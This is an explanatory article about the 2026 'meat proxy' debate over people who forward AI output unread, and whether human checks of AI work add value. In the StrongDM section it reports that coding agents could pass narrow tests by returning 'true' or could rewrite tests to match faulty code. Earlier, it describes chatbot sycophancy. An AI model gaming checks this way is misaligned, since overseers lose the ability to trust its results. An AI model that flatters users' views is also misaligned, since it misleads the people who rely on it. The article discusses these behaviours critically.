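# The "meat proxy" argument: when a person adds value to AI output and when they only pass it on

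## What a "meat proxy" is and what a person can add to AI output

A "meat proxy" is a person who forwards what an AI system wrote without reading, understanding or checking it. The phrase is workplace slang from 2026 that began as a complaint about colleagues. The AI systems are large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These programs learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write answers, documents or computer code on request. The phrase also relates to an older dispute about the role of a person who stands between a machine and the people who use its output.

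Niklas Gruhn, a German software engineer, described the typical case in an essay called "Don't be a meat proxy", dated 3 August 2026. He asks a question in Slack, a workplace chat program, or comments on a colleague's proposed code change. The reply begins "Claude said:", followed by the chatbot's answer, pasted in full. "I can talk to Claude myself," Gruhn wrote. *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, by Mark Carrigan, quotes the passage at length. Gruhn admitted that he had sent people such replies too. He did not object to using a chatbot, as long as the sender reads the answer, checks it and replies in their own words.

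### Where the term came from

Frank Allenby used the term before Gruhn did, in a blog post of 31 March 2026, *Meat-based LLM proxies*, about the experience of talking to a model "via a meat proxy". Gruhn's colleagues at least label the text they paste, whereas Allenby's proxies present it as their own for the whole conversation. They put whatever you tell them into the model and send back its response under their own name. At work, he noticed this in congratulatory messages full of company values and buzzwords, from people who didn't talk that way over coffee. He also met it among friends, who would put a grievance to a chatbot and copy back its verdict.

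Disagreement troubled Allenby most. A chatbot tends to take its user's side, a tendency called sycophancy, so a proxy who holds an opinion gets it back with new support. The other party can't argue the proxy out of it, because the proxy isn't doing the reasoning, and can't persuade the model either, because it adopts whatever position the proxy holds. Allenby wrote that he ended up less willing to engage at all. He was reporting personal experience and measured nothing, but his complaint goes further than Gruhn's about time lost to a long answer, because Allenby could no longer have a discussion with the person he was trying to talk to.

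It is disputed who coined the term. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about LLMs, credited Gruhn on the day the essay appeared, then added an update pointing to Allenby's earlier and "more fleshed-out" use. An online guide to San Francisco slang, sf-isms' *Meat proxy*, lists the March post as anonymous and as the earliest match it could find, and leaves open who coined the term. Going by the dates, Allenby used the phrase before Gruhn, who made it popular. Gruhn may well have arrived at it independently, because both words were already in use. In computer networking, a proxy is a server that passes messages between two other machines. People in technology circles have for years used "meat" as a deflating word for humans. The New York Times' *To AI executives, we're all just 'meat computers'* (2026) describes a 2022 post in which Elon Musk wrote "Our computer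 is made of meat!" and linked to a 1991 story by Terry Bisson about aliens who cannot believe that flesh thinks. The idea of a person as a mere component is older still, if a reader's comment under *meat proxy* on Jason Kottke's blog is right about the Finnish expression "leather relay".

Willison's link helped the essay spread. It reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew more than 1,800 points and 700 comments, according to sf-isms. One X post about the phrase drew roughly 490,000 views. By 26 August the press was covering the phrase, and Tangermann (2026), in *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI*, predicted that the insult would catch on. That same month, recipients of pasted output found a retort, "AI;DR", short for "AI; didn't read". An X post containing only that term collected more than 16,000 likes, according to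 Kitson (2026), in *The fight against AI workslop*. In November the Macquarie Dictionary shortlisted "AI;DR" for word of the year, according to Mulder (2026), in *From 'AI;DR' to 'Marrickville pause'*.

Some programmers cheerfully adopted the label. Allwork.Space's *"Meat Proxy" Is The New Insult For Coworkers* (2026) mentions developers who defend a division of labour in which one person handles communication with the AI and another handles the reverse. In a Russian report for Lifehacker, Viltovsky quotes an engineer who says carelessness is the users' fault and has nothing to do with AI. There is also a case against the insult itself. In *AI Could Have Written This*, Sarkar (2025) studied "AI shaming", the habit of thinking less of people because they use AI, and he treats the phrase in his title as a classist slur. A plainer word for someone who passes on AI output unchanged and unchecked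 is "relay", which leaves open whether the person deserves scorn.

### Why people forward output unread

Until recently, a page of text was evidence that someone had spent time on it. Alex Martsinovich's *It's rude to show AI output to people* made this point before the label existed, and the etiquette site *Stop Sloppypasta* quotes his argument that writing used to take more effort than reading, so a text carried an "innate proof-of-thought". An LLM produces the page in seconds, while reading it carefully takes minutes and checking it properly may take an afternoon. If the sender skips the check, the recipient has to do it or go without one. In an article that Willison (2025) excerpts, Kate Niederhoffer and her co-authors use the term "workslop" for AI output that looks like good work but leaves the effort to the receiver.

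Spelling, structure and confident tone are about as good in a wrong answer as in a right one, so a quick skim turns up nothing to object to. Often the sender could not judge the content anyway, and it is easier to paste it than to admit to not understanding it. Gruhn, an engineer, gives the example of a line Claude wrote for him, in which he had to look up almost every word: "NATS control-plane events: stream leader election / R3 quorum re-form during pod churn." NATS is a system that programs use to pass messages to one another. The line means, roughly, that the servers holding copies of a message stream had to choose a new leader while the software around them was restarting.

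Workplaces can make this worse. Envisioning's *Meat Proxy* (2026), a glossary entry, blames offices that reward "visible turnaround", since a manager can see a fast reply in Slack but not whether anyone verified it. The entry offers no data, though the incentive is easy to recognise. It also links the habit to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists described long before chatbots.

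### Five things a person can do

Suppose a company's invoicing service crashes several nights a week, and a manager asks the engineer who maintains it why. The engineer pastes the question into a chatbot, which returns six hundred words listing nine possible causes. The first is a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. The engineer pastes the whole answer into the manager's chat window.

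The manager could have obtained the same list alone. The manager is now worse off in one respect, because the list came from the engineer, who knows the service best, and so looks like the engineer's opinion. The engineer could have done at least five things instead.

A person can add value by choosing the question and supplying context. The engineer may know that the crashes began after last month's release and happen at two in the morning, when a large export runs. The manager's question included neither fact, and a model given both has a much narrower problem to solve. Armin Ronacher, a programmer whom Willison (2026) quotes, has asked for such details from people who report faults in his software. The AI-written reports he receives are full of guesses about root causes, and he would rather have the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error.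 Rupert (2026), in *claude no*, would rather receive the sender's prompt than the chatbot's answer, because the prompt at least shows how the sender understood the problem.

How much this contribution is worth depends on the tools. An AI agent is an LLM that can use tools to do things like search files or run programs, without a person directing each step. An agent with access to the service's logs could find the two o'clock pattern without help. The engineer could then add only what nobody wrote down, for instance that a large customer had asked for the export to run twice. Some engineers don't have even that knowledge. Florian Herrengt, quoted in Willison (2026), imagines a team on its fourth attempt to fix the same bug. Someone asks the developer who worked on the feature where its data comes from. The developer doesn't know and suggests asking Claude, and the two of them watch text fill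 the screen with no idea whether any of it is true.

**Checking the result.** Our engineer can do better than that pair by opening the chart of the service's memory use on the night of the last crash. If the line is flat, a memory leak is very unlikely, and the engineer should remove it from the top of the list. A checker is a person who reads AI output and can correct or reject it before anyone uses it. Reading alone isn't enough here, because the six hundred words might be coherent and still wrong. To find that out, the engineer needs the chart, which the chatbot never had. A checker can also make things worse by misreading the chart and striking out the right answer.

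**Deciding whether to use it.** Suppose the true cause is that the export ties up every available database connection. The company could move the export to another hour, undo last month's release, or put up with the crashes until the quarter's invoices have gone out. A correct diagnosis isn't enough to choose between these options, because the choice also depends on what the company can tolerate and who has the authority to decide.

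Many organisations formalise this step with a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve, or can change, what an AI system produces before it takes effect. For example, an agent might prepare the new export schedule and then wait for the engineer to press a button. This ensures that someone approves the schedule, but not that they read it first. An engineer who approves every request unread is nominally checking the output but contributes about as much as someone who only passes it on.

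**A person can answer for the output.** If the new schedule sends every customer two invoices, someone has to explain the mistake, repair it and take the consequences. In *a screed against ai slop*, Silverchair, a company that makes software for publishers, gives its staff the rule "You own every word you send", which applies whether or not they typed the words. A person can answer for a result without having improved it, and the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, quoted in Willison (2026), expects companies to employ some people as "meat shields" to do this.

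A person can also add to AI output by acting on it physically. The crashes might instead come from an overheating server in an office cupboard. An LLM can identify the likely fault from the temperature readings, but someone has to open the cupboard and change the fan. They don't need an opinion about the diagnosis to do that.

One person may do all five, or five people may do one each, and the technician with the new fan is useful without having checked anything. A relay, in the strict sense, does none of the five. Real cases are often less clear. *Don't paste the AI, please*, a satirical page that offended recipients can send to the offender, allows people to quote the useful part of a chatbot's answer if they explain why it is useful. Someone who does this has read the answer and made a choice, even if most of the words are still the model's. Adding "Claude said" above the full six hundred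 words is honest and warns the manager to be careful, but the answer is still unchecked. People can also relay a chatbot's questions. Renney (2026), in *Are you a meat proxy?*, complains of people who ask for his view, feed it to a chatbot and send him its follow-up questions unfiltered, which can go on forever.

The five contributions fit a question like the manager's, where all that matters is finding the cause and fixing it, but they fit Allenby's congratulatory message badly. Charity Majors (2026), in *Confessions of an Unrepentant Slop Snob*, distinguishes functional from relational uses of language. Her company, the software firm Honeycomb, had split over AI. Half the staff were furious about twenty-page documents and replies that opened with "Claude says…". The other half felt they were working faster and better than ever, and were sick of human drafts full of errors that one pass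 through an AI would have caught. Majors sympathized with both camps. She suggests that people readily accept AI-generated text when it does a functional job, as a formal proof does, and resent it when the value lay in a particular person having thought or said the thing, so a thank-you note that the sender only passed on from an AI fails even if every word is accurate.

Much of the argument over meat proxies is about which of these contributions still matter, and people take five main positions. Gruhn and those who agree with him hold that relays are redundant. Others would remove the checker too, because they think human checks are no longer worthwhile. Defenders of oversight want to keep the checker but change the job so that real checking takes place. A fourth group argues that a person is needed because someone must answer for the output, whatever wrote it. A fifth argues that AI still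 needs people to act in the physical world. These groups disagree about whether people who check AI output catch its errors, whether a person in between adds information or loses it, and whether penalties and written rules make people check. There is evidence on each question.

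## The argument that passing on unread AI output adds nothing

Gruhn argues in only a few sentences that a person who passes on AI output unread adds nothing to it. The recipient can put the question to the model directly, which is faster than waiting for a colleague to do it and lets the recipient decide what background to give the model. Gruhn also argues that reading AI output takes effort, because the text is long, dense with jargon and, in a phrase that Carrigan reproduces, "frequently contains all too plausible nonsense".

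The argument depends mostly on the first claim, because speed and control only matter to someone who has a model to ask. Speed matters least, since a colleague who pastes the answer promptly doesn't take much longer than the ten seconds that the programmer adamthedeveloper, in *Don't Be a Proxy Between Me and Your AI*, says he needs to type a question into a chatbot. Control of the context matters more. The manager who asked why the invoicing service keeps crashing may know that a very large customer signed up last month, but may not have thought to tell the engineer. The manager could mention this in a direct conversation with the model as soon as the answer touched on heavy use. An engineer who only relays the question types in the manager's one line or a paraphrase of it, and the manager can't see which.

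A manager who asked Claude directly would also get long, unreliable text, so the person relaying it is harder to blame for that problem. But the manager could ask Claude for a shorter version, or ask what a claim is based on, and get an immediate reply. With a relay, every follow-up has to go through another person and back. adamthedeveloper describes pushing back on one point in a colleague's suspiciously balanced answer, waiting through a minute of silence, and receiving another equally polished paragraph.

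Gruhn calls a reply in the sender's own words "a decent certificate that you've done the prior steps" of reading and checking. But a model can rewrite its answer in a casual voice on request, so a reply that sounds like the sender no longer proves much. A follow-up question is a better test, because an engineer who has understood the list of causes can explain why the second one is unlikely, while someone who only passed the list on has to go back and ask the model.

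### What a person in between is worth

A short formula helps to separate what a checker contributes from what a relay contributes. Start from the same AI output going straight to the reader, with nobody in between, and let V be the value of putting a person there:

V = (p·d − (1 − p)·f)·L + K − c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, and d is the share of wrong outputs that the person catches and corrects. The rate of false corrections, f, is the share of right outputs that the person turns into wrong ones. L is the loss from a wrong answer, K is the value of any context the person adds, and c is the loss from time spent and delay. L, K and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. The formula uses the same loss for a false correction as for a model error, though the two won't always be equal.

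Suppose the engineer checks the chatbot's diagnosis before sending it. In this invented example, the diagnosis has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one wastes ten hours of the company's time. The engineer catches half of the wrong diagnoses and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. Checking then saves (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.05) × 600 minutes, which is 36 minutes on average. Suppose the engineer also points out that the crashes coincide with the export at two in the morning, which saves the manager half an hour. If the whole job takes the engineer 20 minutes, V is 36 + 30 − 20 = 46 minutes.

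Someone who passes on unread AI output catches no errors, makes no false corrections and adds no context, so d, f and K are all zero and the formula reduces to V = −c. For a single pasted message, c may be only a few minutes, which would make the value of relaying only slightly negative.

In practice, passing on unread output can be worse than adding nothing. If the sender gives the model less background than the recipient would have, K is negative. The recipient may also mistake the text for the sender's considered opinion and skip a check they would otherwise have made, which the formula omits. But the formula also omits the authority to decide, responsibility for the result, and physical work, so someone whose V is negative may still be needed for one of those.

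If a better model lowers the chance of error to 5% and nothing else changes, the engineer's corrections do more harm than good. By the formula, their value is (0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.05) × 600 = −13.5 minutes, before subtracting the engineer's time. With these values of d and f, the corrections help only when p is above f/(d + f), or about 9%.

### Luu's dilemma

Dan Luu (2026), in *There's no point at which turning your brain off will work*, argues that even if models improve until their output is good enough to pass on unread, this would not help the relay. In early 2025 Luu began to notice people who had an LLM write code or summarise a text and assumed that it had worked, often with silly results. By September 2026 he was impressed by how far this got people. He wrote that the software he tried "sometimes actually sort of works", though not well enough that he would want to use it. He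 grants that models may come to produce average software this way, or even great software without any human in the loop.

Luu concludes that relaying unchecked output never works for the employee. While the output is poor, the employee delivers poor work. Once it is good, the company can run the model in a loop and lay the employee off. The formula is consistent with this, because the relay's contribution, −c, doesn't depend on the chance of error. A better model makes the output more valuable but doesn't change what the person relaying it contributes.

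Luu supports his claim that unchecked output was still poor in September 2026 with cases he came across. In one, the standard steps in a commercial product led users into a loop that most programmers could probably escape but a typical customer probably could not. In another, someone learning the card game Dominion asked ChatGPT for help, and about half of the advice was wrong. Luu thinks they played worse than a generally good player would with no advice. He adds that the next big model release might reverse this.

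Luke Burton, in a comment that Luu prints, gives a reason to expect some work to keep needing people for longer. His team spent months using AI agents to convert a project to Bazel, a tool that builds programs from source code. Many of the requirements were unwritten. An engineer on such a job might find code that behaves oddly and need to know whether a customer depends on that behavior. Or they might spend days preserving a feature and then learn that nobody uses it any more. Burton asks how anyone could "meat proxy" their way through that. He also suggests that people whose agents succeed at everything may be giving them work that is too easy.

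The other half of the dilemma is weaker. It assumes that the employer can tell when the output has become good and has no other reason to keep a person there, such as wanting someone to blame. It also considers the employee's interests over the long term, but someone who relays good output for two years before anybody notices has still earned two years' salary. That salary doesn't pay for anything the person adds, though, so it lasts only until the employer looks closely.

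### Disagreeing with someone who isn't doing the reasoning

Gruhn and Luu judge relayed output by whether it is useful. Allenby's complaint in *Meat-based LLM proxies* is that nobody can argue a proxy out of a position, and this would apply even if the output were excellent. In an ordinary disagreement, each person can weigh the other's reasons and either change their mind or explain why not. A proxy holds a position but leaves the reasoning to the model, so a good counterargument only gets another rebuttal.

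Something similar happened to adamthedeveloper when a stranger wrote to him on LinkedIn, saying they wanted to learn how he approached problems in distributed systems (software that runs across many machines). He explained his reasoning at some length, and they went back and forth until he found out that the stranger had been using an AI to debate him the whole time. He wrote that he would happily have answered the person's own half-formed questions all day.

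*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from a survey of Microsoft employees about colleagues' use of AI. One respondent found it insulting when a colleague used an AI's legal analysis to argue with them in the respondent's own area of expertise. Of the roughly 990 people who answered an open question about good and bad practice, 165 objected to colleagues who treat the model's answer as settling the matter.

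A recipient who only wants to find out the answer can judge a pasted rebuttal on its merits, whoever wrote it, but they could have consulted the model alone, as Gruhn says. If they need a colleague to agree to a plan and carry it out, a sound rebuttal helps little when the colleague hasn't understood it. But Allenby's argument depends in part on the model supporting its user's position. Output that contradicted the proxy might move the discussion along, provided the proxy read it.

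Passing on AI output may add something when the output is a request. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes colleagues who connect their ChatGPT to Slack. He wrote that people there really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the coworker asked. If so, a coworker who personally sends an AI-drafted request adds something even without changing a word, perhaps because a person who asks a favour also owes one. Brockman was giving an impression from one company, and the exception would not cover someone who passes on an AI's answer to a question.

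### Who pays for the time the sender saves

Passing on unread AI output wastes more time in a document than in a message to one person, because a document has more readers. Clay, a company that makes sales software, built a policy around this problem. Sophie Alpert (2026), in *Why Clay Has an AI Writing Policy*, explains that she wrote it for the engineering team after noticing more documents that were too long and had sections that didn't quite make sense. The policy now covers the whole company, as well as job candidates who prepare written material for an interview.

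Clay lets its staff use AI to brainstorm, draft and proofread, but they must stand behind every idea and sentence. An author who is asked what a line means may not reply that the AI wrote it and the reader should ignore it. Alpert gives two reasons. First, writing is a way of thinking, so a project plan or a review of what went wrong serves as "proof of thought", and an author who skips the writing probably understands the subject less well. Second, one person writes a document and many read it, so every extra minute of confusion is multiplied by the number of readers.

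Suppose an author saves 30 minutes by having a chatbot expand some notes into a project plan and sending it out unedited. If six colleagues each lose 10 minutes working out what the plan means, the team loses 30 minutes overall. With three readers, the time lost would equal the time saved, and with two, the team would gain 10 minutes. The practice wastes time whenever the readers together lose more time than the author saved.

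If only time matters, Alpert's argument is strong for a document that goes to a whole department. It is much weaker for a reply to one colleague, because it holds only if that colleague loses more time than the sender saved. Her point about thinking doesn't depend on the number of readers. If the plan was meant to make its author think the project through, the 30 minutes were the useful part, and the team loses the benefit of them even if nobody reads the plan.

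*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), an article in the Harvard Business Review, reports the best-known attempt to measure what readers lose. Researchers at BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and at Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. They asked whether people had received any workslop in the past month, how long it took to deal with, and how it changed their view of the colleague who sent it.

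BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that about 40% of respondents had received workslop. Each case took around two hours to resolve. BetterUp put the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since 10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12 is about $8.9 million. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents also estimated 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop.

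Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told the accounting magazine AB that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. According to Information Age, the $186 is based on respondents' time estimates and reported salaries. If it counts the full two hours, AI added roughly a sixth of it, or about $31 a month. A sender who saved more than 20 minutes by using AI would therefore have saved the company a little time overall.

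Workslop also overlaps only partly with relayed text. A sender can read a draft carefully and still send something useless, and a correct answer isn't workslop even if the sender never read it. Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced a colleague's text, which is easier when the text is bad.

The same team's later work, *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also covers senders. It reports a representative survey of 962 American full-time desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop, and they estimated that they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. More people, 52.7%, admitted to having sent some. The difference may arise because recipients don't notice some of the workslop they receive, or because senders apply a looser standard for what counts. BetterUp's *The case for conditions* describes these senders as people who say some of their AI-generated work is unhelpful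 or low quality.

Sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, or worked in organisations that encouraged AI use and where people felt less safe speaking up. These are correlations, and BetterUp sells coaching that promises to improve such conditions. But the correlations count against the idea that people who just pass on AI output are simply lazy. One Microsoft employee told Choudhuri and colleagues that everyone dumps their work into AI, and added, "I do too, because they tell me to."

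BetterUp's *Workslop*, a 2026 page for Canadian managers, reports a survey of nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. The survey ran from September 2025 to March 2026, so its sample may include some people from the first survey. Among the Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month. About half of the people surveyed thought less of the sender's creativity, capability and reliability afterwards, and 42% trusted the sender less. Lost trust may well be the greater harm, because it affects how carefully people read everything the sender writes later, including the good work.

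At Microsoft, where AI tools are already part of routine work, 63.6% of those who answered Choudhuri and colleagues' open question said that a sender should read and verify AI-supported work before passing it on. Another theme, which the researchers call "Your saving is the reader's bill", came up in 18.9% of answers. Respondents raised these themes unprompted, so the 81% who didn't mention the second one didn't necessarily disagree with it. Three AI models sorted the answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved. The survey records what people at one company think colleagues owe them, and it is good evidence that Gruhn's irritation is common, but it doesn't measure how often senders skip the check. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) give an indication in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*. In their global research, 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied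 on its output without evaluating it, a figure that covers both people who did so once and people who do it daily.

### Cases where passing it on might help

Relays have their defenders too, and most of the defences describe a situation in which one of Gruhn's claims fails.

The recipient may have no access to a model, or may not know how to prompt one. Without access, they would otherwise get no answer, so the sender does them a service by relaying one. Even in the US technology sector, only 42% of employees used AI daily in 2026, according to a figure cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, though many of the rest presumably could have. This defence doesn't help Gruhn's colleagues, who know that he uses Claude. A recipient who has never used a chatbot is also less likely to know how plausible its mistakes look, and so has more need of a sender who checks the answer. If the sender is better at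 prompting and improves the answer with a well-chosen question or extra background, they have added context (K) and are no longer only passing on output.

Another defence is that the sender has labelled the text. Clay allows its staff to quote AI output that falls short of its standards if they mark it clearly, and Alpert gives the example of a colleague who writes that Claude offered an idea and asks whether it is worth looking into. Labelling helps the recipient, who then knows not to take the text for a colleague's judgment, but it doesn't make the text shorter or more accurate. Fourteen people in the Microsoft survey complained about warnings to "please verify" attached to AI output, and one of them felt that the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME".

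Alpert's example works better because the sender picked out a single idea and asked a question about it. Another Microsoft employee approved of a note saying that a prototype was AI-written and that the sender would validate particular parts in the next version. The recipient then knows the state of the work, and the sender still has to do the checking.

Gruhn's advice to reply in your own words is hard on people who write in a second language or have dyslexia. They may write a message and have a model translate or correct it, for fear that mistakes would make them less credible. They have a good defence, because the ideas are their own and the recipient couldn't have got them from a chatbot. Some respondents at Microsoft accepted AI as a way to communicate more clearly, as long as the sender could judge the result. That is difficult for a sender with a weak grasp of the language, who may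 not notice a change in meaning, and Alpert argues that every rephrasing causes one. Sending the original alongside the translation lets the recipient check. The defence doesn't apply to a sender who has a model compose the content as well.

Sometimes nobody else would have asked the question. An engineer wonders whether the export might also be slowing down the payroll system, asks a chatbot and posts the answer. The manager could have asked the same thing in ten seconds but would never have thought of it. The engineer has contributed a good question, but the six-hundred-word answer is still unchecked, and the manager didn't request it. Rupert, who prefers prompts to answers, also objects that pasted output burdens experts, who end up doing unpaid quality control on the model. Posting only the question, or the question and the one sentence of the answer that seemed important, would keep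 the engineer's contribution and spare the manager most of the reading.

A blunter defence blames the person who asked, because they should have tried a chatbot before interrupting a colleague with a question it could answer. People made the same point in the 2000s by replying with a link to "let me google that for you", a site that mocked the asker by performing the search. The criticism is sometimes fair, but one Microsoft employee wanted colleagues to assume that the employee had already asked the AI. Someone who has done that and still needs help gains nothing from a second copy of the answer. If the sender isn't sure, asking "Have you tried Claude?" is quicker than pasting six hundred words.

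Some people deny that they only pass on AI output. When adamthedeveloper challenges his colleagues, they tell him that they make the decisions, or that they agree with the AI's answer anyway. He replies that a person who agrees with the AI 99% of the time is a rubber stamp, and he asks them to name a recent time they disagreed with it and explain why.

The question is useful, but his percentage proves less than he thinks. If the model is right 99% of the time, a perfect checker would also agree with it 99% of the time. From the outside, that checker and a relay look the same until the model is wrong, when the checker stops the error and the relay passes it on. With p at 1%, d at 1, and no false corrections or added context, V is 0.01·L − c, so even a perfect checker is worth paying for only when a wrong answer costs more than a hundred times as much as a check.

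## The argument for removing the human check as well

Even a perfect checker is hard to justify when the model is right 99% of the time, and a real checker misses some errors and introduces others. Some people conclude that companies should remove the person who checks AI output as well as the person who only passes it on. They think a careful reader was worth paying when models often made mistakes, but becomes a net cost once mistakes are rare. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), chief technology officer of the security software company StrongDM, wants engineers to ask of any task, "Why am I doing this?" He implies that the model should be doing it instead.

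Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions, makes a similar case on behalf of patients. Medical Economics (2026) quotes its argument that renewing a blood pressure drug someone has taken unchanged for two years takes little clinical judgement but still has to wait for approval. A patient who can't get an appointment for three weeks may skip doses and run a higher risk of a stroke. If so, the check endangers the patient as well as taking up the doctor's time.

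### How a falling error rate changes the value of a check

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong answer costs a company $1,000 (L in the formula for V). A conscientious checker catches 60% of the wrong answers (d), turns 2% of the right ones into wrong ones (f), adds no context (K = 0), and costs $20 per check (c). The table shows what happens as the model improves and the checker stays the same.

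| Chance that the output is wrong (p) | Saved by catching errors | Lost to false corrections | Cost of the check | Value of the check (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60.00 | $18.00 | $20.00 | $22.00 |
| About 6.5% | $38.70 | $18.70 | $20.00 | $0 |
| 2% | $12.00 | $19.60 | $20.00 | −$27.60 |

At an error rate of 2%, the checker would lose the company money even if they worked for free, because false corrections cost more than catching errors saves. This is true whenever the error rate is below about 3.2%.

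The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If a wrong answer costs $10,000, the check pays for itself at any error rate above about 3.5%. If a wrong answer still costs $1,000 but the checker spoils only 0.5% of right answers, the break-even rate is about 4.1%. With both changes, it is about 1.2%. The break-even rate can also rise. The errors that a better model still makes may be harder to spot, and if the checker catches only 30% of them, with the other original numbers unchanged, the check breaks even at 12.5%. Only trials that compare AI alone with AI plus a person can show which rates are realistic.

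The company also has to know the error rate, which it usually learns by having someone check outputs. Checking only one output in twenty costs an average of $1 per output instead of $20, and may be enough to show that the model has become worse. A company that does this uses people to measure how often errors occur rather than to catch individual errors.

### When checking means doing the work again

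Relins and Birks, policing researchers at the University of Leeds, give a different reason to doubt human checks. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), they argue that human review is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks public services want to give to general-purpose AI (AI built on LLMs).

They contrast it with narrow AI, which developers build for one task. A face-matching system, for example, gives an officer a score and has a known error rate. The officer doesn't repeat the calculation, but decides whether the match fits other facts, such as whether the suspect was in hospital that night. An LLM that summarises a case file does the analysis the officer would otherwise have done. To notice that the summary omits an important witness, the officer must either know the file already, and so not need the summary, or read the file, which is the work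 the LLM was supposed to save.

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to read a file and summarise it, and an LLM needs one. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the police save 14 minutes. If the analyst skims the summary for five minutes, they save 54, but the analyst won't find the witness missing from the summary. The police get most of the promised saving only if they relax the review.

Someone who wants to remove the checker could accept all of this. Relins and Birks, however, use it to warn about governance and don't propose automating the work. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have developed ways to test it on particular police tasks, and to prefer narrow tools where those would work. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so they see no agreed way to count the wrong ones. Without one, the police can't know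 whether the error rate is low enough to drop the check. They also may not know how much harm an error could do, because a supervisor may rely on a routine-looking incident summary to decide whether someone vulnerable needs protection.

The argument is strong for omissions, which a reader can find only by going back to the source. It is weaker for errors that are easier to spot than to avoid. The engineer with the crashing invoicing service could rule out a memory leak by looking at one chart, without knowing the real cause. That is a counterexample to Relins and Birks's claim that a reviewer who can find an error must already know the correct analysis or be able to derive it. Sometimes a computer can do the whole check, as when a program confirms that every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. Programmers who remove human review hope that automated tests will do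 something similar for ordinary software.

### Software that no person has read

In July 2025, StrongDM set up a three-person team whose rule was that people must neither write nor review code. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team that October. He was surprised that its product managed users' permissions across several connected services, because he thought security software was the last thing anyone would build from unreviewed AI code. McCarthy traces the decision to late 2024, when a new version of Claude began to make long programming jobs more correct as it worked, whereas earlier models had accumulated errors until the program failed.

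The team soon found that ordinary tests were a poor substitute for a person reading the code. A test is a short program that checks whether other code gives the right result. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", and McCarthy notes that an agent could also rewrite the test to match faulty code. The team therefore began to write what it calls scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the codebase so that the agents can't tailor their code to them.

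Simulated users then work through the scenarios, and an LLM helps judge the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of attempts that would probably satisfy a real user. It runs the scenarios on imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can try thousands an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services.

This approach is expensive. McCarthy says teams that spend less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI have room for improvement. Willison works this out at about $20,000 a month per engineer and says the approach interests him far less at that price. Some of the money pays for writing the code rather than checking it, but removing the human reader doesn't reduce c to zero.

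Many programmers now rely on automated checks for at least part of their work. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published "loops", instructions that let an agent do a job, check the result and try again until it meets a goal. Half relied mainly on a check with a definite answer, such as whether a program runs without an error. Ten relied mainly on fixed rules, 11 on another model's judgement and only one on a person's approval. The loops came from a public catalogue, so they show how enthusiasts design this kind of work, not how well it turns out. Macedo warns against trusting a model's opinion as much as a test with a definite answer. By that standard, StrongDM's satisfaction score is fairly weak evidence, because it depends on an LLM's judgement.

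Tests and scenarios also cover only what somebody thought to specify. Suppose an agent notices that the invoicing service runs the same large export twice and removes the duplicate. All the tests pass, because nobody wrote one requiring both exports, which a large customer had asked for. Luu describes a well-known programmer who declared programming solved, claiming that Claude had handled projects in many fields as well as an expert. All the projects Luu looked at either failed or worked very badly. One of them, a program for playing a board game, was weaker than a much simpler one that an LLM could write and tune. A weak program like that might still pass every test of whether its moves are legal.

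But a person reading the code might miss these problems too. The customer's request isn't in the code, and the easiest way to find out that a program plays badly is to play against it. The objection is a good reason to have people who know what the software is for write the scenarios or try the product, but a weaker reason to have someone read every line.

Another objection is that an automated checker can miss errors because it has the same flaws as the model it checks. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of its outputs and the checker misses 10% of errors at random. Then 0.2% of outputs contain an undetected error. If half of the errors instead come from a flaw that both models have, the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so 1.1% of outputs contain an undetected error, more than five times as many. Macedo recommends using a different model as the judge, but this helps only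 to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

StrongDM's imitation services could have this problem. According to Willison, agents built them largely from the real services' public documentation. If Slack behaves differently from its documentation, the product and the imitation could both be wrong in the same way, and every scenario would still succeed. One of the team's engineers says they reduced this risk by requiring the imitations to work with widely used software written for the real services. That software has been used with the real Slack, so testing the imitation against it adds information that the agents didn't produce.

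StrongDM's public account doesn't report how many faults reached customers, or how many a human reviewer would have caught. It shows that a small team can build working software this way, but not that the software is safer or cheaper than reviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds that the rule against review reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

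### Prescription renewals in Utah

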